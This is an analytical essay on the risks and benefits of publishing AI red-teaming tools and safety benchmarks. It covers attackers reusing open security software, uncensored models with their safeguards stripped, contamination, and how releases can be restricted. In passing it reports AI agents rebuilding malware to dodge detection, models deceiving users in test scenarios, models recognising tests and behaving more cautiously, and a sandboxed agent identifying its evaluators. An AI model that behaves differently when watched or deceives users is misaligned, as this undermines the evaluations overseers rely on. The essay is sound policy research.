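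GTG-1002 clearly benefited from open-source software, but we don't know how much. Anthropic describes the group as well resourced, so without that software it might have built or bought replacements. A Russian espionage group in the 2026 report had its own malware, which AI agents rebuilt whenever security products detected it. Even that group used an open-source library to automate WhatsApp, so attackers also benefit from software unrelated to security.

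The link between tool and harm is clearer in a case of criminal hacking. A French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them with TruffleHog, an open-source program that finds passwords and access keys left in code. Anthropic says this search and a separate supply of stolen GitHub keys provided the logins for most of the operator's confirmed breaches, so TruffleHog probably contributed to some of them. But companies can run the same program on their own apps and cancel any exposed keys before a criminal finds them.

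PentAGI, a public framework in which AI agents carry out the steps of an attack, is closer to AI safety software. Anthropic reports that several operations ran on frameworks like it or on modified versions. One user was a lone activist who got into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations, many of them connected with European politics. *Cybench* also came with hacking agents, but they were built for practice problems, so an attacker would probably prefer a framework made for real targets.

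Attackers may also have less need for public software now. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had written. Someone like that could ask a model for a simple scanner instead of downloading one. This weakens the argument that publishing a scanner helps attackers much, but AI also makes a published scanner easier for an unskilled person to modify.

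### An older dispute over attack tools

Computer security specialists have argued for years about whether to publish attack tools. The security researcher Paul Litvak summarised both positions in a *VB2020* paper (Litvak, 2020). Critics say that free tools arm attackers and spare them from having to develop their own. Supporters say that the tools teach defenders, keep penetration testers up to date and help bring new people into an understaffed profession. Litvak wrote that there was very little evidence for either view.

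He tried to provide evidence of this by measuring how often attackers used open-source tools. Information Security Buzz (2020) reports that he compiled data on 129 tools. The researchers built leading tools with many different settings, recorded the patterns in the resulting code and searched for those patterns in millions of samples of malicious software (Virus Bulletin, *The OST map*). PortSwigger's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* reports that attackers most often adopted tools for controlling a computer remotely and for inserting code into a computer's memory.

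The study provides strong evidence that attackers copy public code. It doesn't show how many attacks would have failed without that code, because a criminal who copied a library might otherwise have written one. Copying can also make malicious programs easier to detect. Litvak used the shared code to write rules that detect malicious programs containing it. Trend Micro's *From Defense to Offense* notes that security products often recognise well-known tools, so criminals may disguise the code before using it.

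TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack* reports a 2020 count of the servers that criminals used to control infected computers. Of these, 1,441 ran Cobalt Strike and 1,122 ran Metasploit, together 25% of the total. That implies about 10,250 servers, of which Metasploit accounted for 11%. Metasploit is open source, but Cobalt Strike is a commercial product, so charging for a tool doesn't keep it away from criminals. The researchers thought both were popular partly because their good documentation and graphical interfaces helped inexperienced attackers. A safety project that makes its scanner easier for students to use may also help inexperienced attackers.

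### Does publication cause more attacks?

Research on software flaws suggests that disclosing them can help attackers, at least for a while. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), Arora and colleagues (2006) found that attacks became more frequent in the short run after a flaw was disclosed and after a fix was released. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) found that disclosure made attacks happen earlier.

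*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) describes a study by Bilge and Dumitras, who used data from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. But attackers had already been using the flaws for an average of 312 days, and in one case for 30 months. Both sides can therefore cite the study, since many more attackers used the flaws once they were published, but earlier victims had no warning while the flaws were secret.

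The 100,000-fold figure also doesn't measure harm, because it doesn't include the number of successful attacks. If 10 attacks a month all succeed before disclosure, and a million a month all fail against repaired computers afterwards, attacks have risen 100,000-fold but publication has helped defenders.

Much of the harm also starts without any publication. Charrier and Weiner tracked 138 exploited flaws that became public in 2023, and *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* also summarises their work. Attackers had used 97 of the flaws (70%) as "zero-days", meaning before a fix was available. A later announcement can't have started those attacks, although it may have spread them.

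Publishing a working attack is closer to what a red-teaming tool does than announcing a flaw is. Householder and colleagues found public attack code for 3,164 of 75,807 flaws, or about 4%. Half of it appeared within two days, but the average was 91 days because some appeared much later. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* calls such code and real attacks "only loosely linked". Many flaws with public attack code are never exploited, and many attackers use unpublished code.

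Defenders can be slow to respond to published attacks. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) examined 45 flaws, 37 of which had a published rule for spotting an attack in a computer's logs. For 33 of those 37, public attack code appeared before the rule, typically 22 days earlier. During that time, attackers could use the code while defenders had no public rule to detect it.

The same paper presents a system that turns public attack code into detection rules. The system could interpret every relevant step of the code for 651 of 1,186 flaws that attackers were known to have exploited. This is a defensive use of dangerous material, but the figure measures how much code the system can handle, not how many attacks it has stopped.

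These results apply best to a red-teaming tool that includes a new, working attack on a particular chatbot. They apply less well to a general scanner that contains well-known tricks, and least well to a framework such as Inspect, which contains no attacks until someone adds one.

### Counting models without safeguards

Some people who remove an open-weight model's safeguards publish the modified model. Three studies have counted these "uncensored" models on Hugging Face. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) also summarises Sokhansanj's work.

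| Study | Number found | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs, 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies | Models whose safeguards somebody deliberately removed |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | 11,598 | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any |
| Sokhansanj, 2025 | 8,608 | Models identified as uncensored, which complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests |

We can't add these numbers together, because the studies probably counted many of the same models. Their methods also had different weaknesses. 10a Labs used one AI model to classify about 17,700 candidates, without human checks. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) inferred whether a model was uncensored partly from the models and data used to make it. All 84 models tested in a random sample were uncensored. That makes an error rate above about 3.5% unlikely, but it can't show how many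 of the models had lost safeguards they once had. The most popular model in that study, with over 19 million downloads, was an ordinary model that came without safeguards.

According to 10a Labs, published interpretability findings and open-source interpretability software have helped people remove safeguards from models. This is the clearest known link between open safety work and a use that many of its developers would oppose, but it doesn't show what people did with the models afterwards.

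10a Labs' own data show why supply is a poor measure of harm. People published about 89 new uncensored models a month until late 2025, when somebody released software that automated the removal of safeguards. The monthly figure then rose to about 338. The release probably caused much of this increase, but perhaps not all of it. In early 2026, 54% of new models were recorded as made with the software, which leaves about 155 a month that weren't, far more than the earlier 89.

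The number of applications using such models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to at least 140 a month by late 2025, but the growth had begun to accelerate months before the new software came out. 10a Labs concludes that developers responded more to how easily they could install a model than to how many models existed. A fourfold increase in the number of models therefore doesn't imply a fourfold increase in use, let alone in harm.

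Evidence about applications is more useful, though still incomplete. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub and classified 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, for example because they were designed for fraud or for writing malicious software. The other 75% could have legitimate uses. The study doesn't identify victims, and some of the malicious programs may never have been run.

Lin and colleagues looked more directly at criminals and found 52 websites running on uncensored models. They also found 32 listings about these models on three underground forums, where experienced users taught newcomers to build cheap alternatives to criminal chatbots. This shows that criminals want the models and exchange advice about them. Some of the models' output was sexual role-play involving children, and producing such material can itself be the harm. For hacking and fraud, showing harm would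 still require linking a model to an actual attack.

### Is the evidence of benefit any better?

Supporters of open tools can name defenders who use them. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an early version of Petri before Anthropic released the tool publicly. Nobody can name a comparable attacker. But defenders have good reason to announce that they use a safety tool and attackers have good reason to hide it, so a longer list of known defenders doesn't show that defenders benefit more.

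There is less evidence that these users have made AI systems safer. In Petri's first large trial, Anthropic's own staff found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates in simulated scenarios, so the trial isn't an example of outsiders finding faults. The scores also can't show whether the companies behind those models changed anything in response. A fault found in a transcript shouldn't count as a benefit until somebody repairs it, if a modified model on Hugging Face doesn't count as harm until somebody misuses it.

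The app flaws that the *MobileCybench* researchers reported come closer to that standard. But the researchers found them while building the test and could have reported every one without publishing it. The reports are therefore a benefit of doing the research rather than of publishing the tool.

Outside users do find faults in the tools themselves. The engineer at the UK institute who praised bug reports from Inspect Evals users was describing a benefit of open publication, since those users needed access to the tests to notice the problems. Better tests should lead to better decisions about AI models, but nobody seems to have traced a particular decision to one of these fixes. Promptfoo's user count shows only that the software is available and popular, just as download counts do for uncensored models.

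The table grades the main claims and lists the evidence that would help most.

| Claim | Status | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers use ordinary open-source security tools | Documented | How much time or skill the tools save them |
| Open interpretability work has helped people remove safeguards | Documented | What people then did with the models |
| Governments and researchers use open safety tools | Documented | How many faults in AI systems they found and developers repaired |
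| Attackers use red-teaming tools made for AI | Inferred from their use of similar software | A confirmed case, perhaps from the records of banned accounts |
| Publishing a new attack on a chatbot leads to more attacks | Inferred from research on software flaws | Successful attacks before and after a release |
| Open safety tools help defenders more than attackers | Unknown | Repairs and successful attacks resulting from the same tool |

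## What can a project withhold while staying open?

When developers can't tell whether releasing an evaluation would help attackers, they can publish some parts and withhold others. The parts are the code that runs it, the questions, the answers and grading notes, examples of successful attacks, and the results. An open-source licence covers only what they publish. The owners of a chemistry test, for example, could publish the scorer, so that a student can still find bugs in it, and keep the questions on a private server.

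*BioDisclose* (2026), a test of how much dangerous biomedical detail a model reveals under pressure, has an itemised release plan. The public gets the risk categories, the scoring rubric, the analysis code, the overall results and outlines of 24 scenarios. Placeholders replace sensitive names, quantities and procedures in the published prompts. Readers can therefore check the method and the arithmetic, but not whether the original wording of a prompt was misleading.

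Projects have six main ways to hold something back.

| What the project does | What it can prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Removes hazardous items | Anyone learning from those items | The test measures the worst knowledge only indirectly |
| Keeps some questions private | Developers training models on them | Outsiders can't find mistakes in them |
| Vets users | Casual and anonymous misuse | Staff time, and the exclusion of people without connections |
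| Waits for a repair | Attacks on people who have no fix yet | Slower publication |
| Runs the test on a controlled server | Copying of the questions | Computing, security and trust in the operator |
| Forbids harmful use in the licence | Misuse by organisations that fear a lawsuit | The work is no longer open source |

### Removing the worst questions

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, released a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make biological, chemical or cyber weapons. They wanted to measure this knowledge and to support research on "unlearning", which alters a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. Questions about the most dangerous steps would have made the test a study guide, so they asked about related topics instead. They then screened the questions:

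1. Experts flagged anything they considered sensitive, and the team dropped it at once.
2. Two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question, because most of the concerns were about those subjects.
3. With help from outside lawyers, the team assessed the release against US export controls, which restrict the sharing of some weapons-related information.

The team removed 122 biology questions and kept them as a private set. Two open models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. Removing the most dangerous questions therefore seems to have had little effect on the public set's accuracy, at least with the models of early 2024.

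The public questions were still useful for research. The team's unlearning method cut one model's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, when guessing would give 25%. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57%, although it also lost much of its basic virology knowledge. Manifund, through which the project received $190,000, says in a fundraising appeal that WMDP became the standard test of hazardous knowledge in unlearning research. Dan Hendrycks, who chose the grant, was also one of the benchmark's senior authors, so Manifund's claim is not independent evidence.

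Screening has to work before the first release. Li and colleagues reported 4,157 questions, but *ICCU* (2026), a later unlearning study, counts 3,668. The developers may have removed some after the release, possibly for reasons unrelated to safety, but anyone who had already downloaded the first version could have kept the full set.

### Waiting for a repair

A project can reasonably wait to publish details of a software flaw until developers have fixed it. *CyberGym* (2025), a test of AI agents' hacking skills, uses only flaws that developers had patched at least three months earlier. If agents find new flaws during testing, the researchers will withhold the attack inputs until a patch is available or 90 days have passed. *ExploitGym* (2026), which tests whether agents can turn flaws into working attacks, has the same rule.

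The 90-day limit means researchers may publish an attack on a flaw nobody has repaired. Without a deadline, though, a company could keep a flaw secret indefinitely by doing nothing. Repairs can take a long time even when maintainers cooperate. *MobileCybench* reported 23 new flaws, and maintainers had confirmed 12 and patched only seven when the paper came out.

The researchers could still publish their code, the test environments and 495 automated checks, because the checks don't describe particular flaws. For example, one check detects whether an attack has changed the phone location recorded by a home-automation system, a change that could unlock the owner's front door. The check works whatever flaw the attacker used. Other people can use these checks to score new attacks without being given the old ones.

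*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes a more restrictive release. Its researchers withheld the private targets, attack instructions, patches and full logs, but published anonymised outcomes so that others could repeat the statistical analysis. They acknowledge that this limits independent reruns of the experiment. An outsider could find a mistake in the averages but probably couldn't tell if a target was badly built.

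### Choosing who gets a copy

Nobody can patch dangerous biological knowledge, so developers of biology tests often restrict access to them. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes 542 prompts written by experts. A model should refuse 398 of them when they come from ordinary users and answer the other 144, which are harmless. SecureBio, which developed the test, considers requests for access from organisations with a track record in AI safety research.

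SecureBio also posts models' scores on a public tracker. In the first round, the strictest of 52 models handled 96.4% of the dangerous prompts correctly, while the lowest-scoring model was more than 90 percentage points behind and answered the vast majority of them. These results put pressure on developers with weak safeguards, but they could also help a malicious user choose a model, so withholding the prompts doesn't remove all the risk.

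Vetting has its own weaknesses. Marshall and colleagues, discussing which scientists should get sensitive answers from AI models, point out that people can share passwords or pretend to be someone else, and that intentions are harder to verify than identity. The same problems apply to datasets, and a project also can't recall a file it has shared. Vetting also excludes some useful people who have no track record to show, such as the doctoral student who repaired a chemistry scorer.

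*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tests whether agents notice biological hazards hidden in research tasks. Only two of its 107 evaluations are public, which is enough to show the format but not to judge the other 105.

Even approved researchers may not get full access to the models they want to test. *MobileCybench* tested Claude Opus 5 under Anthropic's programme for verified security researchers, and the model still refused in 42.4% of runs. AI agents may also make restrictions on code easier to get around, because withholding a tool's code achieves little if an agent can rebuild the tool from the paper that describes it. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published tests of whether coding agents could recreate biological AI tools from limited information, and considered the implications for managed access.

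### Can a licence forbid harm?

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) introduces HarmURLBench, a collection of 1,405 web pages related to harmful requests, each labelled by how far it opposes or enables the harm. To get the data, researchers have to identify themselves, receive manual approval, and agree to use it only for research and not to pass it on.

These conditions conflict with the Open Source Definition, which doesn't allow a licence to exclude any person or field of activity. A "research only" condition excludes a company that wants to build a filter, and a "no harmful use" condition excludes whatever the owner considers harmful. A developer who combined 50 packages with such terms might have to comply with 50 different definitions of harm. Harm would be especially hard to define for a red-teaming tool, because a company testing its own chatbot and a criminal attacking it can send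 the same prompts.

Licence terms are also hard to enforce, because the owner has to find the people who break them before suing. An anonymous fraudster who already risks prison has little reason to fear a copyright claim. A bank's lawyers might tell its security team to avoid a tool with vague conditions, so such a licence could deter more defenders than criminals. It is more useful against an identifiable company, such as an AI developer that trains on a test after agreeing not to.

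HarmURLBench's approval process probably prevents more misuse than its terms do, because it comes before the download. But the labels are under the MIT licence, which normally allows redistribution and so seems to conflict with the promise not to pass on the data. A project that vets people before giving them open-source code has a similar problem, because any approved user can legally publish a copy.

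A project can avoid some of this confusion by using an open-source licence for its code and separate terms for its data. It should then describe only the code as open source.

### What does the UK institute keep back?

Besides Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute publishes an Engineering Playbook, which explains how to isolate untrusted code, manage access to models and run large tests. The Institute describes this as opening "parts of the research stack", and the playbook links to code where it exists.

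Many of the tests in Inspect Evals were already public. When Allaire announced the collection, he said it included most of the benchmarks leading AI companies commonly reported. Publishing new versions made these tests easier to run but probably revealed little that was dangerous.

The institute, however, has published results from its own chemistry and biology tests while keeping the questions private. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reports that the institute tested models on more than 600 questions written by experts and announced that several models did about as well as people with PhD-level training.

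The AI Security Institute keeps some of its methods and results secret. Under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute (2024) said that it kept details of its methodology confidential to prevent manipulation and would publish only some results. In a review of its first year, it explained that results often contain sensitive material. Secrecy is therefore meant to keep dangerous information from malicious users and to stop AI companies from preparing their models for the test.

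### When a model has already seen the questions

Contamination occurs when test material gets into a model's training data. Suppose a public test has 200 questions and a model can answer half of them. Its developer then trains it on a web page containing 60 of the questions with their answers, and the model memorises them. It now gets those 60 right, along with half of the other 140. Its score rises from 50% to 65%, but it is no better at answering questions outside the test.

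Contamination would make a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge, but it can make a model look safer on a test of refusals. If a model refuses half of all harmful requests and its developer trains it to refuse 60 of the 200 harmful requests in the test, it will refuse 65% of the test but still comply with half of new ones.

An AI developer may train a model on a published evaluation by accident or on purpose. Jay Bailey, the technical lead of Inspect Evals, suggests that people who want to publish an evaluation ask whether they would be happy for AI companies to train on it or try to raise their scores. He might accept this for a test of moral reasoning under uncertainty, but perhaps not for a test of advanced mathematics.

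Some developers withhold test questions even when the material isn't especially dangerous. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026) describes VirBench, a test of how well AI systems retrieve data about viruses. Its code is public, but researchers have to ask for the full dataset, because models could memorise public answers.

A project can also publish the questions with a marker string, a long random piece of text that appears nowhere else. AI developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. Outsiders can give a model the beginning of the string and ask it to continue. If the model completes the string, it was almost certainly trained on something containing it.

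A marker only helps if developers look for it. It can't stop anyone from deliberately training on the test, and it is lost if somebody translates the questions or copies them to a forum without it. A model that can't complete the marker string may still have been trained on the questions.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) uses both a marker and a private set, which contains 132 of its 440 tasks. The test, a joint project of the company Gray Swan AI and the UK institute, measures whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks such as fraud. Its tools are imitations, so no real emails or payments go out.

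A private test set can reveal contamination. If the model in the earlier example took a private test of the same difficulty, it would score about 50%, and the 15-point gap would be suspicious. But a small private set can miss slight contamination. AgentHarm's 132 private tasks are 33 scenarios in four versions each. With only 33 independent scenarios, the standard error of a score could be almost nine points, so a five-point gap would be very weak evidence of contamination.

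### When a model recognises a test

A model may be able to detect a test even when the questions are secret. An implausible user or an obvious opportunity to misbehave may reveal that the scenario is a test, and the model may then act more cautiously than in real use.

With Petri 2.0, Anthropic achieved a 47.3% reduction in how often Claude models said in their reasoning that they were in a test. Rewriting the scenarios alone achieved a 21.7% reduction, and the classifier alone achieved 37.2%. These reductions are relative, so a model that had mentioned being tested in 40% of conversations would still mention it in about 21% after a 47.3% reduction.

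Anthropic expected the changes to also make models less likely to recognize a test without saying so, but had no firm evidence of how much. Newer models don't necessarily recognize tests less often, since Gemini 3 Pro mentioned being tested noticeably more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Even when the test questions are private, agents may also find clues in the computer system that runs the test. In April 2026, the UK institute reported that it had put an open-source agent in a sandbox and tried to hide who was running it. The agent still identified the institute and one of the human operators by name, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

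Publishing test scenarios can make later models more likely to recognise when they are being tested, because they may train on those scenarios. Petri's seed instructions are public, but its auditor writes a new conversation each time, so a model can't simply memorise the exchange. It could still learn to recognise the type of situation.

### Running a private test without giving it away

An evaluator who sends private questions to a company's model usually sends them to that company's servers. Andriushchenko and colleagues avoided this by running the models on their own Microsoft Azure deployment, which didn't share their prompts with the models' developers. This isn't always possible, especially with an unreleased model, because the company may not want to hand over the model even when the evaluator doesn't want to share the questions.

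A trusted third party could hold a project's private test sets and its test results. Abbas and colleagues call for a central, trusted protocol for storing and using private test sets, because there is no standard way to do this without risking contamination. They also propose a shared database that records where each result came from, so that organisations needn't repeat one another's tests. They don't say who should run either system or how.

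The operator would need to limit how often companies could take a test. Suppose a company submits 50 equally good versions of a model to a private test of 100 questions, and each score has a standard error of five points. If the chance errors are independent, the best version will typically score about 11 points too high by luck. The company could announce that score without having seen any of the questions. The operator could prevent this by allowing only one or two attempts, or by publishing every score.

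The server would also need strong security, because it would hold secret questions and a model that might try to escape its sandbox. In October 2026, the UK institute described recent security changes to its own tests and said more work remained.

### Who checks a secret test?

Li and colleagues argue that private benchmarks hold back research on measuring and reducing misuse. The public WMDP benchmark supports their argument, since researchers elsewhere could use its questions to develop and compare unlearning methods. Mistakes are also harder to find in a private benchmark. If a private chemistry test marked "(C)" as wrong when the answer was "C", no outside student would find the bug.

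Withholding a test can also give the companies being tested better access than their critics. SecureBio offers BioTIER to AI developers for testing models before release, and several AI companies helped fund its development. Marshall and colleagues say that funders had no role in the prompts, the analysis or the paper. They acknowledge that developers with access could train on the test, and they have withheld some questions to detect this. But a critic without a track record in AI safety may be unable to check the published scores.

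Audited access could solve part of this problem. An outside auditor would sign a confidentiality agreement, read the questions and answers, rerun some of the tests and publish an error rate. If the auditor found mistakes in eight of 100 randomly chosen questions, the public would learn, without seeing any of the test, that roughly 8% of it was faulty. The project could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions before testing began, so that the auditor could later confirm that nobody had changed them.

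The auditor would need to be free to publish criticism. If the project chose and paid for its own auditor, it could pick someone unlikely to criticise it. Even with a good auditor, fewer people would look for mistakes than if the test were public, and the arrangement would cost money that projects such as Inspect Evals have struggled to raise. Students and small organisations could still take part if the server let them submit a new scorer or model and receive only the scores.

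Projects that withhold test questions only to prevent contamination can replace some of them each year and publish the old ones, so that anyone can check how good they were. The owners of a test of dangerous biology knowledge can't safely do this, so they have a stronger reason to pay for an audit.
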